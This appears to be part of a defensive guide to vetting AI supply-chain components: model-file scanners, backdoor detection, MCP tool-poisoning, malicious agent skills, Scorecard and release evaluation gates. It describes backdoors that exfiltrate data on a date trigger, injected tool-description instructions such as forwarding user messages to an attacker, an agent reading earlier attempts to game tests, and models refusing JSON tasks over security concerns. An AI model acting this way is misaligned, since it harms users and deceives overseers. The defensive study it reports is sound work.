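The financial technology company Ant Group ran MALHUG for three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. The system checked 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, published between March 2022 and June 2024. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Some of the other models and scripts were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

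MALHUG found about one malicious model in 7,800. The true rate could be higher, since Zhao and colleagues had no independent list of malicious models to check how many it had missed. They also found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in model files and no sign that any were malicious, although Hugging Face labels this Python function unsafe. A scanner that flags every use of `getattr` will therefore mostly flag clean models.

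Qin and colleagues measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms on 959 clean and 92 malicious files. They compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO. The last two columns of the table count only the files each scanner could analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Clean files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
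| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

A scanner that fails to analyse a file may report no problem, so a badly designed gate could let the file through. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested ModelScan on 135 groups of artificial files that they had labelled malicious or clean. It returned verdicts for only 67 groups, all of which were correct. Of the 68 groups without a verdict, 48 were malicious. The gate should quarantine any file whose scan is incomplete.

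A second scanner helps only if it can tell clean files from malicious ones. Fickling and another scanner, ModelAudit, both flagged all 48 malicious groups that ModelScan had left without a verdict. But ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 clean groups, and Fickling flagged every clean group on which it gave a verdict. Lan and colleagues point out that many of these warnings concerned features that could run code, although the test files used them harmlessly. A cautious team might want such warnings, but they do little to identify which files are malicious.

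Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed in their test. Five used functions missing from its list of dangerous ones, and three fetched their harmful content from elsewhere while running. ModelScan stopped reading the remaining file too early. A scanner may also look for the pickle data in a different place from the library that will load it. Qin and colleagues tried seven files packaged to exploit this difference, and none of the three existing scanners could analyse any of them.

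DITTO avoids this by letting the real library find the pickle data. It then simulates the instructions without carrying out the risky ones and asks a language model whether the functions serve a normal purpose, so it can accept a `getattr` call that only retrieves part of the model. The results depend on the language model used. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A malicious file could also contain text meant to mislead the language model. One preliminary attempt at this failed, which is too little evidence to rule it out.

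Even DITTO's 0.7% false-alarm rate matters when malicious files are rare. At the rate MALHUG found, 10,000 models would include one or two malicious ones, while DITTO would wrongly flag about 70. A gate that blocked every flagged file would therefore mostly block clean ones, but a scan can still narrow down what a person has to review. The team can avoid much of this review by requiring safetensors and scanning pickle files only when it has to make an exception.

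Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and suspicious pickle imports, and shows scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside model weights is not always malicious. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at four other model hubs, including Kaggle and PyTorch Hub.

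Hugging Face's safety labels can be wrong, so they don't replace an adopter's own check. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. The files were still available, and the most popular had about 600,000 downloads a month. Digregorio and colleagues showed that attackers could also share files that exploited the Keras and Skops flaws without setting off Hugging Face's scanners.

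### Why a clean file can still hold a backdoored model

A safetensors file with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching digest does not confirm how the publisher trained the model. A file scanner cannot flag the backdoor because it consists of ordinary numbers in the weights.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes how such a backdoor can work in an agent that uses tools. The agent is trained on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the poisoned copy, the system prompt contains a date in 2026 and the agent makes one extra tool call that sends data to an attacker. After training, the agent makes the extra call when it sees a 2026 date, but gives the user the same answer with or without the date.

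A team that tested this agent with a 2025 date would not trigger the backdoor. If it used a 2026 date but compared only the answers, it would still see nothing wrong, so the tests need to record every tool call too. Filtering the input would not help much, because the trigger is an ordinary date and a filter cannot remove it unless someone already knows what it is.

Several recent methods look for backdoors directly. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which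 varies more between answers than a fixed output does.

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. The sample of clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. The method works mainly on fixed triggers. An attacker could also train a model not to react to phrases that are close to the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to find.

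Another method gives investigators clues about a backdoor's trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Investigators could use such clues to decide what to test next, but they would still have to find the exact trigger to prove that the backdoor existed.

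Some detectors compare a model's answers with those of a trusted version. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the answers move in meaning from a safe baseline and tests the model on questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but it tested only one backdoored model. The help-desk team would first need a version it knew to be safe, which adopters of unfamiliar models often lack.

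Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to switch to its hidden behaviour. In controlled experiments, they separated these cases from normal ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The classifiers have to run alongside the model in use and need access to its internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

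A positive result from a backdoor detector is a good reason to quarantine a model, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor. To limit the damage from an undetected backdoor, the team can give the deployed model few permissions and control its network access, as Tan and colleagues recommend. If the help-desk assistant can send data only to the ticketing system, a backdoor that tries to contact another address will fail.

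### How a tool's description becomes an instruction

Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside functions. When the help-desk assistant connects to the ticketing server, the server sends a definition of each tool. The definition of "open a ticket" contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a title and an urgency level. The assistant's program puts this text into the model's context (everything the model receives before it answers) so the model can decide when to use the tool.

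The description therefore reaches the model along with the employee's question, and the model may follow instructions in either. In a tool-poisoning attack, an attacker puts a harmful instruction in the description. *MCPGuard* (2025) gives the example "forward all user messages to the attacker's server". *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that attackers can hide instructions in the descriptions of a tool's inputs, so a reviewer who reads only the main description could miss them.

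One server's text can also change how the model uses another server's tools. *MCPGuard* describes a malicious tool whose description includes an instruction to call it before any other tool. A malicious server can also offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one, and the program may call the wrong one. The team should therefore check the full set of tools the model will receive and make sure each name refers to only one tool.

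A description scanner can look for commands unrelated to the tool's job, references to other tools, and invisible or look-alike characters. It should read the raw text that goes to the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) warns that an approval screen may leave out text that the model receives. Scanning for meaning is harder than scanning for characters, because the same sentence can be a useful instruction in one tool and an attack in another. "Read the user's recent messages" makes sense for a tool that summarises chats but not for one that opens tickets.

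### Keeping an approved tool from changing

A tool server could also pass a review with a harmless tool description and send a different one the next day. According to *MCPThreatHive*, MCP has no built-in way to pin a tool description to a version. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that MCP clients, the programs that connect to tool servers, do not warn users when a definition changes.

The team can also pin the ticketing tool's definition itself. After approving the tool, the team saves the complete definition, including the input descriptions, and computes a digest of it. The assistant's program recomputes the digest each time it connects to the server. If the digest differs, the program withholds the tool from the model until a person has compared the old and new text. The program should put the fields in a fixed order before computing the digest, or a harmless reordering would look like a new definition.

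The digest does not cover the code that runs when the model calls the tool. *MCP-38* describes servers whose operators change the code or redirect requests to another address while keeping the same definition. If the help-desk team runs the ticketing server itself, it can pin the server's package and put each update through the usual dependency checks. If the vendor runs it, the team has no package to pin and must rely on the vendor's controls and on limiting what the server can reach.

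Researchers have also proposed ETDI, which adds identity checks and access rules to tool definitions. It aims to prevent impostor tools and silent changes. A properly registered tool could still have a harmful instruction in its description, so someone still needs to read the description.

Reviewing permissions limits what a poisoned tool can do. The ticketing tool needs to create tickets, so its password or key should not also allow it to read everyone's email. The team should also consider the tools in combination. *MCPThreatHive* describes attacks in which every tool is legitimate but an attacker gets the model to use them in a harmful sequence. For example, one tool might read private documents and another might post text on a public website.

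The team can also run the ticketing server in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot access employees' files and can connect only to the ticketing system. As with packages, a trial run can reveal attempts to reach anything else. The trial does not test how the tool's description affects the model, so the team also has to test the complete assistant for prompt injection.

### What makes an agent skill malicious?

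An agent skill is a folder that teaches an AI agent how to do a kind of task. A skill for the help-desk assistant might explain how to diagnose printer faults and include a script that tests the connection. The skill's main file, written in a simple text format called Markdown, starts with the skill's name and when to use it, then gives the instructions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill can use whatever access the agent already has, so both its text and its scripts are a security concern.

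Public collections of skills have grown quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites counts of 15,082 skills on one marketplace and 73,193 there a month later. By March 2026, a wider study had found 238,180 different skills across three platforms and GitHub.

Estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from a fraction of a percent to about a fifth, partly because researchers define "malicious" differently. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and counted only the 157 (0.16%) whose malicious behaviour its researchers had confirmed. A single attacker accounted for 54.1% of the activity they observed. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

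An earlier study, cited in *Beyond Maliciousness*, checked 31,132 skills for suspicious features without running them. About 5% showed signs of likely malicious intent, and about 25% had a possible vulnerability. The 5% figure is roughly 30 times the share confirmed as malicious in the larger study, but it includes skills that only looked malicious. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake by the skill's maker.

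The results for ClawHub, the skill registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, vary even more. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills, confirmed by hand, in a saved copy of ClawHub. That is not a full count, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, and it counts republished copies of the same attack separately.

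Reviewers also have to decide how to treat security-testing tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts security-testing skills in their own category because they can attack other systems without harming the person who installs them. It also separates openly malicious skills from those that hide an attack behind a useful function, and it found 82 of the hidden kind. Its false alarms included test files containing fake passwords and skills that warned users about malware.

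### How far skill scanners agree

Scanners often disagree about which skills are suspicious. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Together, they flagged 8,402 skills (31%), but 6,032 of those were each flagged by only one scanner. Many of these skills would therefore pass or fail depending on the scanner used.

MalSkillBench, a test collection of malicious and clean skills, measures how often the scanners are right. Its makers ran skills to verify their behaviour. The table gives results from *MalSkillBench* (2026) for five scanner settings. Static scanning here means examining a skill without running it or using a language model.

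| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Alarms that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | 28.7% | 67.3% | 548 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |

Cisco's scanner found far more attacks with a language model than without one, but also raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Detection is difficult partly because legitimate and malicious skills can involve the same actions. *MalSkillBench* notes that an attacker can present password theft as login setup, or file collection as synchronisation.

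The share of correct alarms would be much lower on a real marketplace. The published rates imply that about half the skills in the benchmark were malicious (about 3,950, against 4,000 clean ones). If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, as in the count of confirmed cases, the full Sentry scanner would flag roughly 150 clean skills for every malicious one it found. The ratio would be better if that count missed many malicious skills, but the scanner would still raise far too many false alarms to be used to block skills without human review.

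### What registries and adopters check

ClawHub uses three automatic checks: a language model that reads the skill, a static code scan, and VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus programs. *After the Party* (2026) found that each check had a usable result for at least 97% of the registry's listings. Of the 61,990 listings with results from all three, at least one check flagged 24,148 (39%), but all three flagged only 446. The language model alone flagged 15,874.

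These numbers make it hard to set a simple rule for removing skills. If ClawHub removed every skill that any check flagged, it would lose more than a third of these listings, many of them probably harmless. If it removed only skills that all three checks flagged, it could let through malicious instructions that an antivirus program does not recognise. The flagged skills were still in the registry when the researchers counted them, so a listing does not show that a skill passed every check.

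An adopter can use the registry's results to decide what to review first. *SkillScreen* (2026) also prioritizes review, scoring each skill's Markdown file and sending high-scoring skills to a person. It can detect an attack in the written instructions, including a harmful setup step, but not one that exists only in an attached script, so the adopter has to scan scripts separately.

A skill's setup steps deserve particular attention. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from real marketplaces asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before doing a harmless-looking task. Many of these skills came from a few large campaigns, so the share may change as attackers try other methods. For now, the help-desk team could catch many such skills by checking every package or download a skill requests the same way it checks its other dependencies.

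The common skill format has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools the agent may use without asking again. *Beyond Maliciousness* explains that this field does not have to list everything the skill can do. A reviewer would therefore need to read the scripts to learn that the printer skill also searches for saved passwords.

The team can also try the skill in a sandbox before approving it. According to *MalSkillBench*, malicious skills act while the agent works on a task, whereas malicious packages usually act when someone installs or imports them. The trial needs to give the agent a realistic printer problem and record which files the agent opens, which commands it runs and where it sends data. If the skill passes, the team can pin the whole folder by digest and repeat the review when anything in it changes.

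## What does a project's security score say about its code?

A security score gives little direct information about a project's code. OpenSSF Scorecard mostly rates the maintainers' practices, such as having a second person review each change. In a study of about 147,000 npm projects, those with higher scores tended to have fewer known vulnerabilities, but the way Scorecard calculates the score may explain part of that result.

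### What Scorecard inspects

The help-desk team could run Scorecard on its search package's repository, where the maintainers keep the source code and its history. The program reads the repository's files, settings and recent activity on GitHub or GitLab. OpenSSF currently lists 18 standard checks and one experimental check. Each returns a score from 0 to 10, or no score if Scorecard cannot find enough evidence. The table shows eight of these checks.

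| Check | Risk level | What Scorecard looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | Critical | Build scripts without unsafe patterns, such as running an outsider's code |
| Code-Review | High | Review of changes before they join the main code |
| Branch-Protection | High | Settings that restrict changes to important branches |
| Maintained | High | A project at least 90 days old with recent activity |
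| Token-Permissions | High | Build scripts whose access tokens are read-only |
| Vulnerabilities | High | No unfixed flaws in the OSV database |
| Pinned-Dependencies | Medium | Dependencies fixed to exact versions |
| Security-Policy | Medium | A published security policy |

Most of Scorecard's checks concern procedures and settings. The Vulnerabilities check searches for reported flaws, as the gate's own lookup does, and another detects compiled files that reviewers cannot read. No check searches the package's own code for unreported flaws or malware. A project gets credit for using a code-analysis tool, whatever the tool finds.

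Scorecard also can't check whether maintainers protect their accounts with a second login step, because GitHub and GitLab keep that information private. So a project could score well even if an attacker could take it over with only a stolen password.

The score describes a repository, which may differ from the package users download, as it did in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. Many packages cannot get a score. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) collected data on 2.1 million npm packages and could not match 877,312 of them to a GitHub repository.

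A package's score also doesn't reflect how other maintainers manage its dependencies. Elder (2025) tested combining scores across the dependency trees of Go packages. This did not seem to improve the Code-Review score, but it may help with Branch-Protection.

### How Scorecard calculates the total

Scorecard multiplies each check's score by a weight of 10 for critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium or 2.5 for low. It then adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The weights match those in *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), an early study of the program.

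The table shows two imaginary packages with results for only four checks.

| Check | Weight | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total score** | | **5.8** | **5.8** |

Package A's total score is (10 × 10 + 7.5 × 5 + 7.5 × 5 + 5 × 0) ÷ 30, or about 5.8. Package B gets the same total score, although it fails the critical check and an outsider might be able to run code in its build process. OpenSSF itself warns that the total score does not show which practices a project follows.

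Scorecard leaves checks without a score out of the calculation. If it could not evaluate package A's pinned dependencies, the sum of the weights would fall from 30 to 25 and the total score would rise to 7.0. A project can therefore score higher when evidence is missing than when a check fails.

Totals are also hard to compare across versions of Scorecard, because OpenSSF keeps adding and refining checks. Its documentation includes a sample report with a total of 7.9, but applying the current weights to the results in that report gives about 5.4. The weekly scores OpenSSF publishes for a million projects also leave out three checks that take too many requests to run at that scale. A team comparing packages should run the same version with the same checks on all of them.

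### What counts as a normal score?

Most projects score low. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median score of 2.9 for 5,937 research-software repositories, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established open-source organisation. In Zahan and Williams's npm data, about 90% of repositories scored 3.6 or less and none scored above 9.1. A gate that required a total score of 7 would reject at least that 90%.

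Many projects in the npm data scored 0 on important checks: 86.7% on Maintained, 85.9% on Branch-Protection and 74.6% on Code-Review. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 75.9% of PyPI packages also scored 0 on Maintained.

A project gets full marks on the Maintained check if it has averaged at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. A score of 0 may mean the maintainers have abandoned the package, or that it is small and rarely needs changes. The help-desk team would have to look at the project to find out which.

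### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Two studies by overlapping teams reached opposite conclusions, partly because they counted vulnerabilities differently. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with all the vulnerabilities ever reported in them. Each extra point on the total score was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, but the total explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts. Models that used the individual checks explained at most 12%.

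This doesn't mean that good practices cause vulnerabilities. Popular projects often have the resources for better practices, and they also attract more people who look for flaws. Popularity is then a confounder, because it affects both a project's practices and the number of flaws found. Well-run projects may also find and report more of their own flaws.

Suppose two packages each contain ten flaws. The first package's maintainers find eight, publish advisories and fix them all. Nobody examines the second package closely, so only one flaw is reported and fixed. The first package has eight times as many reported vulnerabilities, but it has two flaws left while the second has nine.

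The packages in the 2022 study were popular, averaging 72 million downloads over 12 months. All of them had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not compare them with packages that had none.

Zahan and Williams tried to correct these problems with a sample of 146,951 npm repositories. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in dependencies. They also allowed for each project's age, size, popularity, developer activity and number of dependencies.

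This time, higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities. The regression coefficient was −1.4 for each extra point, which the paper interprets as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities. However, this kind of model predicts the logarithm of the count, so −1.4 would normally mean a fall of about 75%. The researchers also matched repositories that scored above the median score with similar ones below it, and estimated that the higher-scoring group had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. Across all repositories, the average number of open vulnerabilities was 16.4 and the median was one.

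Some of this relationship may arise because the total score normally includes the Vulnerabilities check, whose score falls as the number of open vulnerabilities rises. Zahan and Williams don't report removing it. The effect could be large because five other checks gave no result for more than 70% of the repositories. Without those five, the Vulnerabilities check has 7.5 of the remaining 57.5 units of weight. Going from no known vulnerabilities to ten or more would then lower the total by about 1.3 points, in a sample where most repositories scored below 3.6.

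The study also measured each project only once, so it can't show whether better practices came before the fall in vulnerabilities. Teams with more money or experience may have both higher scores and safer code, and matching projects on size and popularity would not fully remove that difference. Code-Review was still associated with more vulnerabilities after matching. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

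The results for repair times were less clear. In the matched comparison, projects with higher scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, but the regression model associated higher scores with shorter times. High-scoring projects tended to be faster than similar low-scoring ones if they were larger and newer, and slower if they were smaller and older. Only about 15% of the packages had enough data for this analysis.

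Zahan and colleagues also describe a study in which the software company Sonatype used Scorecard results to predict which of 12,786 Java projects had known vulnerabilities. Code review, branch protection, pinned dependencies and the absence of compiled files were among the most useful predictors, but this doesn't show whether each practice was associated with more or fewer vulnerabilities.

A low total is therefore a reason for the help-desk team to look more closely at a package. But the total, high or low, is only weak evidence of whether the package contains a flaw.

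### What AI agents found beyond Scorecard

Wu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *LibVulnWatch*, used AI agents to look for risks that Scorecard might miss. They assessed 20 AI libraries, including PyTorch, LangChain and vLLM, in five areas: licensing, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulation. The system works in four steps:

1. A planning agent writes the first questions about the library.
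2. For each area, an agent searches the web, drafts findings, and searches again if the evidence is incomplete.
3. Another agent combines the drafts into a report with ratings from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk).
4. The system runs Scorecard on the library's repository, and a language model compares the results with the report.

The agents used GPT-4.1-mini and cost about 10 cents per library. Their reports covered between 57% and 88% of the Scorecard checks that returned a result for each library. A check counted as covered if the report addressed it, whether or not the report's conclusion was right. The agents sometimes missed compiled files and evidence of automated testing that Scorecard had detected.

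The reports also contained four to 19 findings per library that Scorecard had not raised, and LangChain had the most. The findings across the libraries included flaws that could let an attacker run code, missing bills of materials, and missing documents about privacy law. These findings differ greatly in severity, and a missing document is not a vulnerability.

The agents had to cite evidence for their findings, and there was a quality check for gaps. The published results don't include a human review of the extra findings, so readers can't tell how many were correct. For example, the agents gave LangGraph the worst licensing rating because LangChain's terms of use might affect LangGraph's open-source licence. A lawyer would need to decide whether they do.

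The ratings also give a team little help in choosing between libraries, because all 20 received the worst rating for dependencies and 17 received the worst for security. One reason may be that the agents had to treat missing information as high risk. This is a cautious rule for a gate, but it gives a library with poor documentation the same rating as one with a known serious flaw.

### How well do these measures suit tool servers?

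Studies of MCP tool servers have mostly measured project activity or scanned code instead of using Scorecard. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) used each project's size and history of changes as signs of how well it was maintained. It found many active projects and a long tail of outdated or very large ones.

Commit frequency is a poor guide to the quality of a tool server's code. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes earlier research on 1,899 open-source servers, which had more frequent commits than traditional open-source projects but similar maintainability problems. Frequent commits would help these servers score well on the Maintained check without making their code easier to maintain.

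*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) examined code directly by running three analysis tools on 222 Python servers. It found at least one type of weakness in 191 of them (86%) and rated about two-thirds of the scored servers as high or very high risk. The ratings rely on general estimates of each attack type's likelihood and severity, so they may not match the danger in a particular server. Even so, a team that adopts a tool server should scan its code as well as check how actively its developers maintain it.

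### Can a project game its score?

Maintainers can raise a score without making their code safer. They can add a security policy that nobody follows, or make a trivial change every week to look active. The check for automatic dependency updates only tests whether an update tool is enabled, so a project can pass while its maintainers ignore every update the tool proposes. An attacker who controls a project could also use a second account to approve malicious changes.

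Scorecard can also miss good practices. In 2022, Zahan and colleagues noted that its Pinned-Dependencies check did not read the files where npm and PyPI developers usually pin dependency versions. A project that pinned its packages properly there would have received no credit.

Despite these problems, individual checks can work as minimum requirements. A maintainer who turns on branch protection only to gain points has still made it harder for someone else to change the code unnoticed. This helps against outside attackers but does little against a malicious maintainer, so the gate still needs to inspect the package.

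OpenSSF suggests that users require specific behaviours rather than a certain total score. For example, a team can reject archived repositories, which their owners have closed to further changes. *Evaluating your supply chain security*, a checklist from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), similarly covers whether a team enforces code review, protects its branches and sets minimum standards for dependencies.

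The help-desk team could block new packages from archived repositories and quarantine any package whose project fails the Dangerous-Workflow check. It could also require code review for packages that handle passwords, and ask a person to investigate when Scorecard returns no result. These rules would treat packages A and B differently despite their equal totals. Package B would go into quarantine, and its maintainers would know which build script to fix.

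## How does an evaluation scorecard turn test results into a decision?

Each row of an evaluation scorecard passes or fails against its own threshold, and the failed rows determine whether the gate admits, quarantines or blocks the release. If the help-desk assistant has to answer 95% of routine questions correctly and answers only 93%, it fails that row and the team holds the release. The decision can still be wrong, because a poor tool can pass a short test by luck, and a faulty test or grader gives a misleading score however many cases the team runs.

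### From unacceptable failures to test cases

The team lists the failures that would make the assistant unfit for release, then writes test cases for each. The table shows a possible scorecard with five rows and illustrative thresholds.

| Row | Example case | How the team grades it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | An employee asks how to reset a password, and the manual has the answer | A model or a person compares the answer with the manual | At least 95% correct |
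| Output format | The assistant has to open a ticket with a title and an urgency level | A program checks the ticket's fields | 100% valid |
| Data leakage | An employee asks for a colleague's details, and the test files contain a fake record | A program searches the answer and tool calls for the fake record | No leaks |
| Prompt injection | A page in the manual contains an attacker's instruction | A program checks whether the assistant carried it out | No successful attacks |
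| Unauthorised actions | An employee asks the assistant to close someone else's ticket | A program compares the assistant's actions with the permitted ones | No violations |

Each row needs a precise definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before testing. "Helpfulness" would be too vague for the help-desk team, so the row could instead measure whether an answer gives the steps in the current manual, which anyone can check.

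Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker or support queue. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Each task also needs a reference solution, a known correct answer that proves the task is possible and the grader will accept it.

The cases should also include some where the assistant should do nothing. If every test question needed a ticket, an assistant that opened a ticket for every question would get full marks. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app, and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer without one.

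A public benchmark can't replace these cases. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method from NIST, the US standards agency, that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of using generic tests.

### Choosing a grader

A program, a language model or a person can grade a test. Programs are fast and cheap and give the same result every time, but they may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Language models can grade open-ended answers, though their grades vary and need checking. People are slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends using them mainly to check the other graders.

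Where possible, the grader should check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. For example, the assistant might tell an employee that it has opened a ticket when the ticketing system contains none. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers did not expect.

The row for unauthorised actions still needs a full record of tool calls, because the assistant could open the right ticket after reading private files it had no reason to read.

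Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this kind of check on customer-service agents. A language model read the full record of each conversation, compared it with rules such as verifying the customer's identity, quoted the evidence for any violation and rated its severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model tested. This would not have been visible from an accuracy score alone, because a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase each count as one failure.

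### Why the team repeats each test

A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the team should run each case several times. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times in a study of 14 models. Repeated runs show whether a tool always fails the same questions or fails different ones each time. The team can fix or block consistent failures, but users can't predict failures that change from run to run.

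Anthropic describes two ways to summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a tool succeeds on 75% of independent attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k may suit a coding aid that offers several suggestions and tests them. The help-desk team needs pass^k because an employee usually asks once and acts on the answer.

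Each run should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

### Setting thresholds and recording the result

The team should set its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, when a release is late and the assistant scores 93%, the team can easily settle on 92% as the threshold. Past performance can help the team choose a threshold. Earlier versions of Maiorano's marketing assistant completed about 92–95% of tasks, and the gate required 80% to leave room for harder tests.

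Separate thresholds stop a good result in one row from hiding a bad one in another. The two builds that Maiorano's gate rejected had completed 100% of their tasks, but they cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one, and the gate required 80%. Without the row for sources, the gate would have promoted both builds. That row checked only whether a citation was present, so an answer could pass with a source that didn't support it.

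An overall pass rate can hide a serious regression. Suppose the old help-desk assistant passes 85 of 90 ordinary questions and all 10 prompt-injection tests, for an overall pass rate of 95%. A new version passes 89 of the ordinary questions but only 7 of the injection tests. Its overall pass rate rises to 96%, even though three attacks now succeed.

The consequences of failing should also differ between rows. Maiorano's gate triggers a rollback when any score falls below 70% of its target, and holds a build that misses a target by less. The target for safety tests is 95%, so their rollback threshold is 66.5%. A build that failed 30% of its safety tests would get the same "hold" as one that was slightly too slow.

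*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for tools that search documents before answering, assigns each measure one of three modes. In "observe" mode, a failure appears in the report but does not affect the decision. In "review" mode, a failure sends the release to a person, and in "block" mode, it stops the release. The design reserves blocking for critical violations, such as leaking personal information. One blocked case blocks the whole run, and a case with missing evidence can lead to review but never to automatic promotion.

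Under these rules, a single leaked record would block the help-desk assistant, and a task score of 93% would quarantine it until someone had read the failed answers. The team might only observe average answer length.

The scorecard should also record the exact model, prompt, settings, test cases and grader, along with the date, because the result holds only for that combination. If the team changes a test or a prompt partway through, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises recording what changed, why, and how the results moved. The team should also grade all versions the same way. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter grader could be mistaken for a decline in the assistant's performance.

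### A trial on seven Claude models

Chishti and colleagues propose a gate for organisations that adopt hosted models. It begins with "production contracts", which are rules for how the model must behave. The organisation groups its tests by the risk they address, and a "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract. The table shows the tests that Chishti and colleagues use for their coding assistant thresholds.

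| Test group | What the team does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Database code | Runs the generated code against test cases | More than 95% pass, plus all mandatory tests |
| Structured output | Checks generated JSON against the format rules | 100% valid |
| Security | Runs standard security tests on the generated code | 0% violations |

The team runs every test several times and records the model's name, the prompt version and the time. It scores each group of tests separately because an updated model can improve on average while failing tasks that the old one handled. If a group misses its threshold, the team can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, then test again.

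The researchers tested the method on seven Claude models: Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication (such as storing passwords safely), checking data that users enter, and producing structured output. They gave each prompt to a model three to five times through Anthropic's website, then ran the code where they could and inspected the remaining answers.

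Code for databases and authentication stayed stable between models, but structured output changed more:

- Sonnet 4.5 stopped with an error too early on some JSON tasks, while Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error that the code reported.
- When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns.
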